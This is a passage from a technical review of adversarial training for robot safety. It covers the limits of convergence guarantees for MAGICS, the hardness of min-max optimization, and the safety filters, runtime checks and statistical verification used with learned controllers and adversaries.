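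This removes the contest between two actor networks, but the planned opponent still depends on the current estimate of V, which keeps changing. Teoh and colleagues leave a convergence analysis to future work.

The MADR paper also criticizes ISAACS for favouring caution, since its adversary optimizes against a given controller. The paper's own results contradict this. In a pursuit game between two wheeled robots, with six state variables, an exact grid computation showed that the evader was unsafe in 7.51% of the tested region. MADR marked 7.82% as unsafe, while ISAACS marked only 0.37%, so ISAACS missed at least 95% of the unsafe area. The paper's overlap scores, 0.997 for MADR and 0.928 for ISAACS, obscure this because they measure overlap between the safe regions, which are much larger.

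This affected how often the evaders were caught. From 100 starting states that were safe but close to the boundary, the exact pursuer caught the exact evader 10 times, MADR's evader 17 times and the ISAACS evader 60 times. In a separate test with 100,000 simulated flights of a 13-variable drone in adverse wind, MADR avoided a pillar in 98.9% of flights and ISAACS in 86.6%. Training MADR for the drone took 4.2 hours on one graphics card, compared with 1.7 hours for DeepReach without the planner.

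ISAACS may have been at a disadvantage in these tests. Teoh and colleagues trained all the learned methods for the same number of iterations, with the same network type and learning rate, both typical for DeepReach. With its own settings, ISAACS had rarely classified an unsafe state as safe on the race car. MADR requires the equations of motion, whereas ISAACS and MAGICS require only a simulator, so MADR is harder to apply to a walking robot, whose dynamics change abruptly whenever a foot touches the ground.

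## Where the convergence guarantee stops

Unlike the convergence proofs for these alternatives, the MAGICS theorem covers neural networks. But it relies on strong assumptions that reinforcement learning often violates.

### The equilibrium, the start and the ratio

The theorem assumes that a strict equilibrium exists. Fiez and Ratliff make the same assumption in the two-player case and leave existence outside the scope of their work. The earlier existence result for Stackelberg equilibria requires bounded choices, but network weights usually have no bounds. Even when a solution exists, it may fail the local tests, as the upright controller does in the leaning-robot example. A proof that gradient descent converges to a strict minimum also assumes that the minimum exists. But a loss that grows without limit in every direction always has a minimum, whereas a game with such losses may have no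 equilibrium.

Training must also start in a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, and the proof gives no way to compute how large that neighbourhood is. A warm start like the one in ISAACS might fall inside it, but an engineer can't check whether it does.

The engineer also cannot compute the threshold τ\* in advance, because it depends on the unknown equilibrium. Every ratio τ above the threshold works, so the engineer can keep raising τ until training settles. But if training fails at some τ, the cause could be a ratio that is too low, or it could equally be a bad starting point or the lack of an equilibrium.

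Fiez and Ratliff derive convergence rates for two players, but Wang and colleagues give none for three. An engineer therefore can't use the three-player theorem to determine whether 1.5 million steps are enough.

The claim of convergence "with probability one" is also too strong as stated. The theorem requires the gradient errors to average to zero, but it doesn't limit their size. One large error early in training, when the steps are longest, could push the parameters out of the neighbourhood permanently. *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms* (Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher, 2020) proves that, for a broad family of methods, training converges with a probability as near to one as desired if it starts close enough and the steps are small enough.

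### Redundant weights

The critic's Stackelberg gradient contains H⁻¹, so the matrix H of the actors' second derivatives must be invertible. H is invertible in almost all smooth games, but networks with redundant weights are an exception.

For example, the adversary in the game J = θ²/2 + θψ + ψ²/4 might compute its number ψ from two weights, p and q, as ψ = pq − 1. The equilibrium at ψ = 0 then becomes the curve of weights with pq = 1. At p = q = 1, the second derivatives of J in p and q form a matrix whose four entries are all ½. Its eigenvalues are 1 and 0, so the adversary fails the strict test. The full matrix H has two identical rows, so it has no inverse.

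The theorem no longer applies, but training still converges. The players' gradients keep p² − q² constant in the small-step limit. Near p = q = 1, ψ moves about twice as fast as it would with a single weight, so the controller converges to θ = 0 whenever τ exceeds 1, instead of the usual threshold of 2. The weights settle somewhere on the curve, and every point on it gives the same behaviour.

This suggests that a theorem about policies, rather than weights, could cover redundant networks. The critic's update would need care because Wang and colleagues compute H⁻¹h₂ with a standard linear solver, which requires an invertible matrix. A least-squares solver would handle this kind of redundancy. A small penalty on p² + q² would also select one point on the curve, but it would move the solution slightly.

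### The minimum in the safety loss

The theorem requires L and J to have continuous second derivatives, but the safety loss contains min{g′, Q}, which has a kink where g′ = Q. As Q rises past g′, the slope of the critic's target with respect to Q drops from γ to zero.

Such ties need not be rare, because best play can lead to them. In the one-dimensional system from the first section, with a disturbance bound of 0.4, the adversary pushes the state to a distance of 0.4 from zero and the controller keeps it from going further. The margin there and the safety value of the next state are both 0.6. Similar ties should occur whenever best play holds a robot's margin constant at its smallest value.

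Averaging the loss over many states removes much of the problem. If the states visited in training are spread out continuously, only a negligible share lies exactly on the kink, so the average loss can be smooth. A replay buffer holds finitely many records, so its average loss has many tiny kinks instead of one large one. The engineer could also replace the minimum with a smooth approximation. Because the error accumulates from step to step, an approximation that errs by at most 0.007 at each use would lower the value in the example from 0.60 to about 0.57 with γ = 0.99, which errs on the side of caution.

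The ordinary SAC version also has a kink in the payoff J, because it takes the smaller of two critics' estimates. Training pushes the estimates towards each other, and therefore towards the kink, which occurs where they are equal.

### Learning rates that shrink

The proof requires learning rates that shrink towards zero, but not too fast. Practitioners usually keep them constant or nearly so, as Lotidis and colleagues point out, because constant rates are easier to tune and get near a solution much sooner. With constant rates, noisy training generally hovers around an equilibrium instead of converging to it. Lotidis and colleagues prove fast convergence with constant rates for one family of methods, but only to equilibria at corners of the set of allowed choices, and that set has no corners when network weights are unbounded.

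The speed of convergence depends heavily on how fast the learning rates shrink. Suppose the critic's loss has a curvature of 0.1 near the solution and its learning rate at step k is 1/k. Even without noise, 23% of the initial error would remain after 1.5 million steps, and reducing the error to 1% of its initial size would take about 5 × 10¹⁹ steps. With a rate of 1/k^0.7, the error after 1.5 million steps would be less than a billionth of its initial size.

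Both schedules satisfy the theorem's conditions when the controller's learning rate is 1/k^0.6. But under the second schedule, the critic is still learning about a quarter as fast as the controller after 1.5 million steps, while the proof treats the critic's speed as negligible.

A critic that is only moderately slower may be good enough. In the earlier three-number game, with payoff J = θ²/2 + θψ + ψ²/4 + ωθ and critic loss L = ½(ω + ψ − 1)², let the adversary learn four times as fast as the controller and let the critic follow its Stackelberg gradient. Near the equilibrium, the eigenvalues of the training process solve

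λ³ + (1 − s)λ² + (2 − s)λ + 2s = 0

where s is the critic's learning rate divided by the controller's. All three have negative real parts when s is below about 0.44. A constant ratio below this value is therefore enough in this game, at least without noise. When the critic learns as fast as the controller, the equilibrium is unstable.

### Errors that don't average out

Replay buffers break the assumption about noise. The SAC losses are averages over the buffer, so a random sample from it gives an unbiased estimate of the plain gradients at that moment. But the theorem is about fixed functions, and L and J change with the buffer as the policies change.

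Hsieh and colleagues show how such a gap might close, since their results allow systematic errors as long as these vanish quickly enough. If the policies settle, new records gradually outnumber old ones and the buffer settles too. This makes the assumption plausible late in training, though it doesn't prove that the policies ever settle.

The inverse matrix causes a more persistent error. Samples give an unbiased estimate of each term in the Stackelberg gradient, as Wang and colleagues note, but the combination can still be biased. Suppose that H is a single number equal to 1, and that half of all samples give 0.5 and the other half 1.5. The estimates of H average 1, but their inverses average 1.33. The critic's correction is then a third too large on average, however long training continues. Larger samples shrink this error, so letting the sample size grow could remove it in the limit.

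The SAC version departs further from the theorem because it replaces H with the empirical Fisher matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues. If we make both eigenvalues of H positive in the three-number game but keep their sizes, the critic's Stackelberg gradient at the start changes from +1 to about −2.5. The plain gradient is −1, so the approximate correction gives a result further from the exact value of +1 than no correction would. The code may restore the missing signs, and the SAC controllers performed well. But the proof doesn't cover an approximation to H, so we can't use it to explain that performance.

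### One line of the proof

One line of the convergence proof assumes that ∇²θJ is negative definite. Read literally, the proof therefore covers only equilibria where the actors are in a strict local Nash equilibrium.

The theorem would then be much less useful, because such equilibria are stable at every τ and the faster adversary would be unnecessary. The proof would also exclude J = θ²/2 + θψ + ψ²/4, where the faster adversary is necessary.

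The proof uses the line only to choose a neighbourhood, and the rest requires only that the actors satisfy the weaker minimax tests. Without the line, the argument covers strict local minimax equilibria, as the theorem claims. The three-number game is consistent with this reading, since training converges there for suitable learning rates even though ∇²θJ is +1.

### Games with nowhere to converge

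Even if every technical premise were removed, the guarantee would still require training to start near a solution. Letcher (2020) shows in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization* that no algorithm can avoid this requirement for all games without giving up something else.

He calls an algorithm *reasonable* if it stops only where every player's gradient is zero and avoids *strict maxima*, points where each player could reduce its own loss by moving in any direction. He then constructs a game between two players who each control one number. Each player's loss grows without limit as the numbers grow, so neither player gains by increasing its number forever, but the only point where both gradients are zero is a strict maximum. A reasonable algorithm therefore has to drive both losses to infinity or keep changing the numbers forever. In 1,000 runs of existing methods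 with a learning rate of 0.01, every run cycled.

Training can still fail to converge after a solution is added to the game. Letcher changes the losses inside a tiny disc around the strict maximum, which turns the maximum into a strict minimum for both players. The losses outside the disc stay the same, so training that starts there still cycles or diverges. The disc can be arbitrarily small, so a local convergence theorem can be true and still apply to almost no starting points.

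In these two games, each player also has a loss term of its own, so they aren't zero-sum. For the zero-sum case, Letcher has a separate example, which in the notation used here is

J = θψ + θ²/2 − ψ²/2 − θ⁴/4 + ψ⁴/4

Both gradients are zero only at the origin, where each player is at its own worst point. Letcher proves that descent-ascent and several published refinements almost never converge in this game when their steps are small. His proof uses equal learning rates, but making the adversary learn faster doesn't help. At every τ, players near the origin are pushed away from it, and the fourth-power terms pull them back when they are far out. Since there is no other stationary point, they have to cycle.

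The payoff has two local minima in ψ, one on each side of zero. A very fast adversary stays at one of them while the controller changes θ to exploit its position. When θ reaches about 0.38, that minimum disappears and the adversary moves to the other one. The controller then reverses direction, continuing the cycle.

For a safety engineer, θ = 0 is a sensible answer to this game. The adversary's two best replies to it, ψ = 1 and ψ = −1, both leave the controller a payoff of −0.25. Every other θ guarantees less, and the guarantee at either end of the cycle is only −0.60. But the controller's gradient at θ = 0 is nonzero against both replies, so under Letcher's first requirement a reasonable algorithm can't stop there.

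That requirement can therefore exclude the point that is best for worst-case safety. An algorithm that checked both valleys before each controller step would push θ back towards zero from either side, and it would settle there if its steps shrank. It escapes the impossibility result by accepting a point where the controller could gain against the current adversary but would lose against the adversary's best reply. Finding the best valley is far harder with neural networks than with a single number.

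### Cycles that attract

Hsieh and colleagues study algorithms with noisy gradients and shrinking steps, which includes the actors' updates in MAGICS when the critic is held fixed. Their first example adds a small term to the penalty game:

J = θψ + ε(θ²/2 − θ⁴/4), with ε > 0

Without the extra term, the players circle the origin at a constant distance when steps are very small. With it, half the squared distance changes at the rate ε(θ² − θ⁴). On a circle of radius r, this averages to ε(r²/2 − 3r⁴/8), which is positive when r² is below 4/3 and negative when it is above. The players therefore drift towards a circle of radius about 1.15 from either side, and training converges to a cycle that passes through no stationary point.

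A faster adversary doesn't remove this cycle either. Eliminating ψ from the two equations gives the van der Pol equation, which has an attracting cycle for every positive ε and τ.

More complex updates also fail. The *extra-gradient* method takes a trial step, measures the gradients there, and uses them for the real step. It converges in the exact penalty game, where descent-ascent spirals outwards. But as the steps shrink, the trial point approaches the current one, and extra-gradient and descent-ascent follow the same smooth path. Hsieh and colleagues prove that an attractor of this path attracts all such methods, including those with alternating turns or several steps per turn. The penalty game is a misleading test because it has no attracting cycle, and an arbitrarily small change can create one.

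Training can fail to converge in this example because the payoff lacks curvature for the adversary. If we add ½μψ² to the payoff, with μ positive and small, any τ above ε/μ removes the cycle and training converges to the origin from every starting point. The strictness premise of the MAGICS theorem therefore rules out a real failure to converge.

Their second example satisfies the premise and still goes wrong. Its payoff is

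J = ψ(θ − 0.45) + φ(ψ) − φ(θ), where φ(z) = z²/4 − z⁴/2 + z⁶/6

and it has a solution at about θ = 0.41 and ψ = 0.08. The second derivatives there show that it is a strict local minimax equilibrium, stable at any τ above about 0.8. At equal learning rates, two cycles surround it. The inner one repels, so training that starts outside it moves away from the solution and ends up on the outer one, which attracts. Hsieh and colleagues call such solutions "forsaken". The outer cycle survives even when the adversary is extremely fast, in which case θ swings between about −0.06 and 0.96.

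Both failures also appeared in their simulations with constant steps, with several methods that use second derivatives, and with Adam, a popular optimizer that adapts its step sizes. The average of the path sometimes settled at a point that wasn't a solution. Letcher and Hsieh et al. both say it is an open question whether such cycles occur in large networks.

### The cost of searching

A cleverer algorithm might avoid cycles by searching more widely, but its usefulness would then depend on how long the search takes. In *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020) ask only for an approximate local solution, where neither player can gain more than ε by moving at most δ. If δ is small enough compared with ε, every smooth game on a closed, bounded and convex set has such a solution.

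Finding it is *PPAD-complete*. PPAD is a class of problems in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find. The standard example is a huge network of one-way roads in which each junction has at most one road in and one road out. If we start at one end of a path, the path must have another end, but following the roads to it could take exponentially many steps. No known method solves all PPAD problems in polynomial time, which means time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

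Daskalakis and colleagues explain why games are harder than ordinary minimization. If two players both reduce the same loss, it falls at every step, so its current value measures their progress and they can never return to an earlier point. In a zero-sum game, one player lowers the payoff and the other raises it. The same values can therefore recur along a path, so they reveal little about progress, and the path can even close into a loop. Daskalakis and colleagues use this to build payoffs whose improving moves trace out a hard search problem. They also prove, without any unproven assumption, that an algorithm that can only query payoffs and gradients at points it chooses may need exponentially many queries.

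Their proof depended on *joint constraints*, under which one player's choice limits what the other may choose. This is a serious restriction, because the bound on a shove doesn't normally depend on the controller's weights. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) shows that joint constraints can make the problem PPAD-hard (at least as hard as everything in PPAD) when they differ between the players, even if the payoff is bilinear, as in the penalty game.

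Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, removed the restriction by proving that the problem is PPAD-hard even when each parameter can vary between 0 and 1 independently of the others. The usual way to build a hard game is to make one player imitate the other, but in a zero-sum game the other player would then try to move away. Their construction uses this conflict by making the distance between the two players' variables represent a signal in a logic circuit. At any solution of the game, either all the signals are correct, which solves a hard circuit problem, or two sets of variables nearly coincide where they should differ, which gives the solution to a second hard problem built into the payoff.

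That result still assumes that PPAD contains problems that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* needs no such assumption. It replaces part of the circuit with a black box and proves that the number of queries required can grow exponentially with the number of parameters, even for an algorithm with unlimited computing power between queries.

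Even payoffs with a simple form can be hard to optimize. In *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) prove PPAD-hardness for quadratic payoffs in which no variable is squared and each appears in at most three terms. Without bounds on the variables, finding a stationary point of a quadratic payoff only requires solving linear equations, so the difficulty comes from working out which variables are at their bounds. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) extends a related kind of hardness to two dimensions. That result can only concern very high precision, since a grid search in two dimensions quickly finds a rough solution.

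Some games fall outside all the results for independent constraints. If J is convex in the adversary's parameters, known algorithms find an approximate local solution in time polynomial in the number of parameters and 1/ε, even when J is not concave in the controller's parameters. If it is also concave in those, they can find a global solution in time that grows with the number of digits of precision rather than with 1/ε.

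The MAGICS theorem is consistent with these hardness results because it covers only training that starts near a solution and doesn't bound how long convergence takes. The hardness results rule out a stronger theorem that guarantees fast convergence from any starting point for every smooth payoff with bounded parameters. But they are worst-case results, and none of these papers examines payoffs from robot safety training, which could be much easier.

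## Why a converged policy need not be safe

Even if training avoids all these problems and the networks converge, an engineer still needs to know whether the controller is optimal against the adversary it trained with, whether another adversary could do more damage, and whether that damage would include a failure before relying on it. A good answer to one of these questions doesn't guarantee a good answer to the next.

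### From convergence to safety

Training can converge to a controller that isn't optimal. The converged A2C half-cheetah baseline earned little more than a third of the MAGICS controller's reward against the adversary it had trained with, so it was far from the best reply to that adversary.

A controller that is optimal against one disturbance can still be exploitable. The leaning robot settles on the best possible lean against a shove from the right, but a shove from the left makes it fall.

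A controller with zero exploitability can still be unsafe. In the one-dimensional system from the first section, the adversary can force a failure from every state if the disturbance bound is 0.6. The best controller still has zero exploitability, because no other controller guarantees a better outcome.

When J is the safety margin, a controller guarantees a margin of V\* minus its exploitability. It is therefore safe if its exploitability is no larger than V\*, so a safe controller need not be perfect. In the leaning-robot game, V\* is 0.5, and a robot that leans by 0.14 has an exploitability of 0.10. It still guarantees a margin of 0.40, so an adversary can't make it fall.

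### What happened in Go

Go-playing programs show how exploitable a strong policy can be. KataGo, an open-source program, became superhuman by training against copies of itself, a method called *self-play*. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes adversaries that were trained specifically to beat KataGo and won more than 97% of their games against it when it ran at superhuman settings. They won by luring KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. Their method was simple enough that human experts could learn it and beat superhuman programs without a computer's help. The attack also worked on other superhuman programs that the adversaries had never trained against.

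The core weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained against the attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested further defences, including a version of KataGo built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained adversaries.

Self-play probably leaves such gaps because each copy encounters only positions that similar players produce. A robot's training adversary is a separate network with the opposite goal, which should help, but it also explores only some of the disturbances that the bound allows.

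### A filter that limits the loss of safety

A safety filter can make up for some weaknesses of a learned policy, because it intervenes before the robot gets into trouble. The gentler filter of Oh and colleagues uses the exact function

Q(x, u, d) = min{ g(x), V(f(x, u, d)) }

which is the smaller of the current margin and the safety value of the next state. Among all the controls that satisfy

min over d of Q(x, u, d) ≥ β(V(x))

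the filter picks the one closest to the task policy's proposal. The function β sets how much of the safety value must survive each step. It increases from β(0) = 0 and never exceeds its input. With β(r) = 0.9r, for example, the safety value can fall by at most 10% per step.

In the one-dimensional system with a disturbance bound of 0.4, the safety value at x = 0 is 0.6. The next state must have a value of at least 0.54, so it must lie within 0.46 of zero. Since the disturbance can move the state by up to 0.4, the filter passes only controls between −0.06 and 0.06. The last-moment filter would pass any control between −0.2 and 0.2.

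The exact version of the filter keeps the system safe forever from any starting state in the largest safe set, where V(x) ≥ 0. In any such state, at least one control satisfies the constraint, because the fallback control achieves a worst-case Q of V(x), which is at least β(V(x)). Whichever permitted control the filter picks, the next state has a value of at least β(V(x)) under every admissible disturbance. Since β(V(x)) is at least zero, the next state is also safe and the same argument applies there.

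### What the learned version loses

Oh and colleagues replace Q and V with a learned critic. They also use a network to quickly find the worst disturbance for each control that the filter considers.

The filter can't rely on the adversary from training. Although that adversary learned faster than the controller, it is a worst case only against the equilibrium controller, and the filter has to evaluate controls that this controller would never choose. As in *Winning a Won Game*, Oh and colleagues therefore train a second adversary against many controllers collected from different stages of several training runs.

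They prove a limited robustness result for this second adversary. Suppose no adversary network with weights within a distance ρ of this adversary's weights can lower the critic's estimate further, in any state or for any control. Then any control that passes the test against this adversary also passes against all those nearby networks.

The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption and leaves out most of what could go wrong. An adversary with very different weights might find a worse disturbance, just as the most damaging shove in the leaning-robot game was far from the one in training. The distance ρ is unknown. The result is also about the critic's estimate, so if the critic is wrong, a control can pass against the true worst disturbance and still lead to an unsafe state. Finally, the fallback may fail the learned test, which might leave the filter with no permitted control.

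### A pendulum with a known answer

Oh and colleagues checked their method on an inverted pendulum, which has only two state variables, so they could compute the exact safe set on a grid. The pendulum fails if it tilts more than 60° from upright. At that angle, gravity accelerates it outwards at 8.7 radians per second squared and the disturbance can add 0.5, while the motor can supply 10 in the other direction.

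The learned safe set nearly matched the exact one and was much larger than the sets from two hand-designed functions. One of these functions in effect assumes that the pendulum can never brake harder than at 60°, where only about 0.8 is left for braking. It therefore accepts an upright pendulum only at speeds below about 1.0 radian per second. However, the equations of motion show that full braking would stop the pendulum in time from speeds up to about 3.0 radians per second.

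For each filter, Oh and colleagues then computed the worst disturbance numerically and started 20 runs near the edge of that filter's safe set. No run failed with any of the three filters. The learned filter thus allowed more states with no observed loss of safety, though 20 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%.

### The quadruped result and its weak point

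No exact answer exists for the simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables. The gentler filter kept it safe in all 50 trials from the first section, compared with 38% for the switching filter. Oh and colleagues explain that intervening at the last moment amplifies errors in the learned value. If the critic is slightly too optimistic, the switching filter acts too late to save the robot, while the gentler filter has already been slowing the decline for some time. The switching filter's jerking also kept the robot from making much progress.

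However, the adversary that pushed the robot was the same network that the gentler filter uses to predict disturbances, so the filter could predict the pushes. A new adversary trained to defeat the complete filter might find pushes that the filter does not predict, but the paper does not test one.

*Winning a Won Game* extends the method to tasks in which a robot must reach a target and then stay there safely. With exact values and under a mild technical condition, the extended filter keeps success possible from almost every state where it was possible to begin with. With learned values, a simulated quadruped jumping a 25-centimetre gap under pushes of up to 30 newtons avoided failure in 86.9% of 1,000 episodes. Some failures may have been unavoidable, since nobody knows the exact safe set for this task either. A filter trained only to avoid failure was about as safe, at 85.6%, but the robot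 completed the jump in 0.7% of episodes.

### Checking every disturbance at runtime

Assurance can also come from checks after training. The check in ISAACS is the strictest, because it doesn't trust the learned adversary at all. At each control step, the filter of Hsu and colleagues does the following:

1. It simulates the proposed control for one step and then the learned safety policy for H more steps, with no disturbance. This gives a reference path.
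2. It approximates the dynamics near this path by linear equations and computes feedback corrections that pull the robot back towards the path.
3. It computes a set that contains every deviation from the path that any admissible disturbance could cause, with an allowance for the error of the linear approximation.
4. It accepts the proposed control only if no state in these sets is a failure and the corrections stay within the motors' limits. Otherwise, the robot follows the last plan that passed.

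The one-dimensional system shows why the corrections are necessary. Suppose the reference path stays at x = 0.2, which requires u = −0.2, and the disturbance bound is 0.4. Without corrections, the deviation doubles at each step and a new disturbance can add up to 0.4, so it can reach 0.4, then 1.2, then 2.8. A correction of −2 times the deviation cancels the doubling, so the deviation never exceeds 0.4. The corrections use up to 0.8 of the available thrust, and the reference control uses the remaining 0.2.

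Hsu and colleagues prove that if a plan passes, the robot is safe for at least H + 1 steps under every disturbance within the bound. A poor safety policy makes the filter reject more controls but can't invalidate the proof.

They tested the filter on the simulated race car, with the exact worst-case disturbance, starting from 395 states where the learned policy could stay safe but the task policy could not. With a horizon of 50 steps, or five seconds, the car never failed. A filter that simulated only the learned adversary was safe in 99% of runs, and one that relied on the sign of the critic's value was safe in 94%. Adding a small safety threshold to the critic's value also eliminated failures, but the threshold needs tuning and has no proof of safety.

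The proof requires accurate knowledge of the state, a model whose errors fit within the disturbance bound, and a true bound on the error of the linear approximation. In the experiment, Hsu and colleagues allowed for the approximation error by enlarging the disturbance bound by 5%, which worked but isn't proven to cover the error. If no new plan passes before the old one runs out, the robot falls back on the uncertified policy. A longer guarantee requires every plan to end in a region where a known controller can keep the robot safe forever.

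The method is also conservative. *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the ISAACS filter intervened five times as often as an exact filter would. The method would be hard to use on a walking robot, because linear approximations become inaccurate when a foot hits the ground.

### Simulating the match in advance

Nguyen and colleagues instead simulate a single match at a time. Their *gameplay filter* tries the proposed control for one step, then switches to the learned fallback, with the learned adversary attacking throughout. The filter accepts the control only if the simulated robot reaches a stable stance within three seconds without falling. For their quadrupeds, one processor core could run about 3.5 matches a second with the full 36-variable simulator.

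A loss in the simulated match is more informative than a win. If the robot loses, the filter has found an admissible disturbance that would defeat the fallback, so its intervention is justified, at least in the simulator. If the robot wins, it has beaten only one adversary, and the ISAACS race car showed that a controller can survive the learned adversary from states where the true worst case defeats it.

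The requirement to reach a stable stance protects against falls that a short horizon would miss. When Nguyen and colleagues shortened the simulated match, the filter intervened more often but remained safe in their tests. A version that only checked for falls within the horizon missed those just beyond it, and at short horizons it caused more failures than using no filter.

In ten runs with a person tugging a rope, the gameplay filter kept one type of quadruped upright seven times, compared with four for a critic-based filter and none for the unfiltered task policy. With the gameplay filter, the weakest tug that brought the robot down peaked at 52.7 newtons, just above the bound of 50. With the critic-based filter, a tug of 40 newtons brought it down. On another quadruped, the gameplay filter kept the robot upright in all five runs in which the tugs stayed within the bound, but so did the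 manufacturer's walking controller.

A harder test in simulation produced very different results. Nguyen and colleagues trained a new adversary against each controller and filter, then played 1,000 games per pairing from the same starting states. The table gives the percentage of games without a failure.

| Controller | Adversary trained against fallback | Adversary trained against gameplay filter | Adversary trained against critic filter | Random pushes |
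| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fallback alone | 37 | 17 | 44 | 88 |
| Gameplay filter | 42 | 3 | 45 | 84 |
| Critic filter | 37 | 10 | 44 | 86 |
| Task policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The gameplay filter survived 84% of games with random pushes, or 89% when the pushes were always as strong as allowed, but only 3% against an adversary trained to beat it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that an adversary learns better attacks when it trains against a robust filter, and this adversary was the hardest for every safety method. But the fallback alone survived 17% of games against it. So in at least 14% of games, the robot could have survived but fell because the filter had let the task policy act.

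Nguyen and colleagues conclude that their method should not be used alone to control a system where failure would be catastrophic. They explain that training is not guaranteed to converge, which can leave the adversary weaker than the true worst case. A local convergence guarantee like the one for MAGICS wouldn't solve this, because an adversary at a local equilibrium can still miss the worst attack.

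### Testing a random sample

Statistical checks accept a small chance of failure and estimate how large it is. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, draw N independent starting states from the learned safe set, simulate the learned policy from each, and count the failures, k. They then find a failure rate ε for which

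sum from i = 0 to k of C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. The left side is the probability of seeing k failures or fewer if the true rate were ε. With confidence 1 − δ, at most a share ε of the safe set is actually unsafe. If none of 36,800 runs fails, for example, ε is about 0.1% with δ = 10⁻¹⁶, which makes an unlucky sample practically impossible.

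*Conformal prediction*, a general method for attaching error bounds to a model's predictions, gives the same guarantee. It sets aside a calibration sample, measures the model's errors on it, and chooses a safety threshold that covers the desired share of those errors. Lin and Bansal prove that the standard form of this method reduces to the sampling method above.

Tolerating a few failures can make the certified set much larger. In a collision-avoidance problem with three cars and nine state variables, Lin and Bansal increased the set's volume by 45%, while the guaranteed level of safety fell only from 99.999% to 99.974%.

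*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara and Yang, 2025) applies conformal prediction to the filter itself. It calibrates when the filter should switch from the task controller to the learned fallback, which gives a probabilistic guarantee for the combined system.

These guarantees cover a typical case rather than the worst case that a safety game considers. The system Lin and Bansal analyse has no disturbance. An engineer could add a learned adversary to the simulations, but the guarantee would hold only for that adversary. Even if only 0.1% of states are unsafe, a task policy might visit them often, or an opponent might steer the robot into them.

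The calibration runs must also be *exchangeable* with future ones, meaning that their order carries no information. A change in the weather or a new task policy can violate this requirement. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) mentions a correction for such changes, but it requires knowing how much more or less likely each condition has become. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) adds that a conformal set can contain a future sample with the promised probability and still be far from the full set of states the system could reach.

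### Certifying whole regions

*Certified reachability learning* tries to prove that every state in a region is safe, using a limit on how quickly the safety margin can change between states. The limit is a number L, called a *Lipschitz constant*, such that moving the starting state by a distance r changes the controller's worst-case margin by at most Lr. If the margin at one state is m, then every state within m/L of it is also safe.

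The radius m/L can be tiny. In the one-dimensional system without feedback, a difference between two starting states doubles at each step, so L is 1,024 after ten steps. A margin of 0.5 then certifies a radius of about 0.0005. The number of such small neighbourhoods needed to cover a large region grows exponentially with the number of variables, as the number of points in a grid does. Certifying only the neighbourhood of the robot's current state while it runs takes less computation.

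The exact safety value can jump, as it does at the edge of the safe set in the one-dimensional system, so it may have no finite Lipschitz constant. Discounting smooths out this jump, but in this system it gives a finite constant only if γ is below about 0.5, and with γ that small, some unsafe states look safe. *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem. Any certificate of this kind still depends on a correct Lipschitz constant for the dynamics, which a black-box simulator doesn't supply.

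### Outside the disturbance bound

The worst-case guarantees do not apply to disturbances outside the bound. In the one-dimensional system, a filter designed for disturbances of up to 0.4 allows the state to reach 0.6. If the actual disturbance is 0.5, the state moves from there to 0.7, 0.9 and 1.3 even under full thrust, and the system fails on the third step.

A learned policy often survives more than its bound requires, as the quadruped did in the MAGICS tug test. Nguyen and colleagues trained their filters only for flat ground, yet one of their robots crossed an area with a slope and foam mounds in all ten attempts. But the theory did not predict either result, so engineers can't count on similar results in other conditions.

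The bound also limits which kinds of disturbance the guarantee covers. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked a walking controller that had been used in a US government competition for robots in underground environments. A learned adversary destabilized the robot on flat ground by introducing small errors in what it sensed. A guarantee against pushes would not cover such errors unless the designer had included them in the disturbance.

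In a simpler experiment, Shi and colleagues trained an adversary that could push a robot sideways in only one direction, and it made the robot fall. They retrained the controller against these pushes, then trained a new adversary that could push in both directions. It also made the robot fall, mostly by pushing in the direction the controller had never been trained against. Robustness to pushes in one direction did not carry over to the other, but this doesn't show that the retraining failed, since the new adversary had more options.

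Nguyen and colleagues compare the bound to the rated load of an elevator. Engineers certify an elevator for every load up to 300 kilograms, not for 95% of such loads, and the certificate doesn't cover heavier ones. The limit is harder to choose for a robot, because ordinary conditions will exceed a limit that is too low, and a limit that is too high may leave no safe state.

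## When the other agents have aims of their own

A disturbance bound can also describe another agent. The designer lists everything that a pedestrian or another robot could physically do, such as moving at any speed up to some maximum, and treats the agent's choice as the disturbance d. If these limits are right, a controller that is safe in the worst case is safe whether the agent is hostile, friendly or inattentive. For safety purposes, the designer can therefore treat the agent as a pure enemy without knowing its aims.

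The drawback is caution. In his research summary, Hu asks whether avoiding a fallen cyclist 99.9% of the time is enough if the car manages it only by always stopping and waiting for the person to move. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) simulates a car approaching someone who is crossing a highway on foot or on a Segway. A pedestrian can cross at up to 2 metres per second in either direction, and a Segway rider at up to 8 metres per second in only one. The car has to allow for a 4-metre range of positions across the road after one second if it has identified the person as a pedestrian, and a 10-metre range if it hasn't.

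### Adding beliefs to the safety game

The car could work out which type of person it faces by watching. Hu and colleagues therefore add the car's *belief*, b, to the state of the safety game. The belief is a list of probabilities, one for each type. A type counts only while its probability is at least some threshold, such as 20%, and D(x, b) is the set of actions open to the types that count. Leaving out the target and the sensor noise, the Isaacs equation becomes

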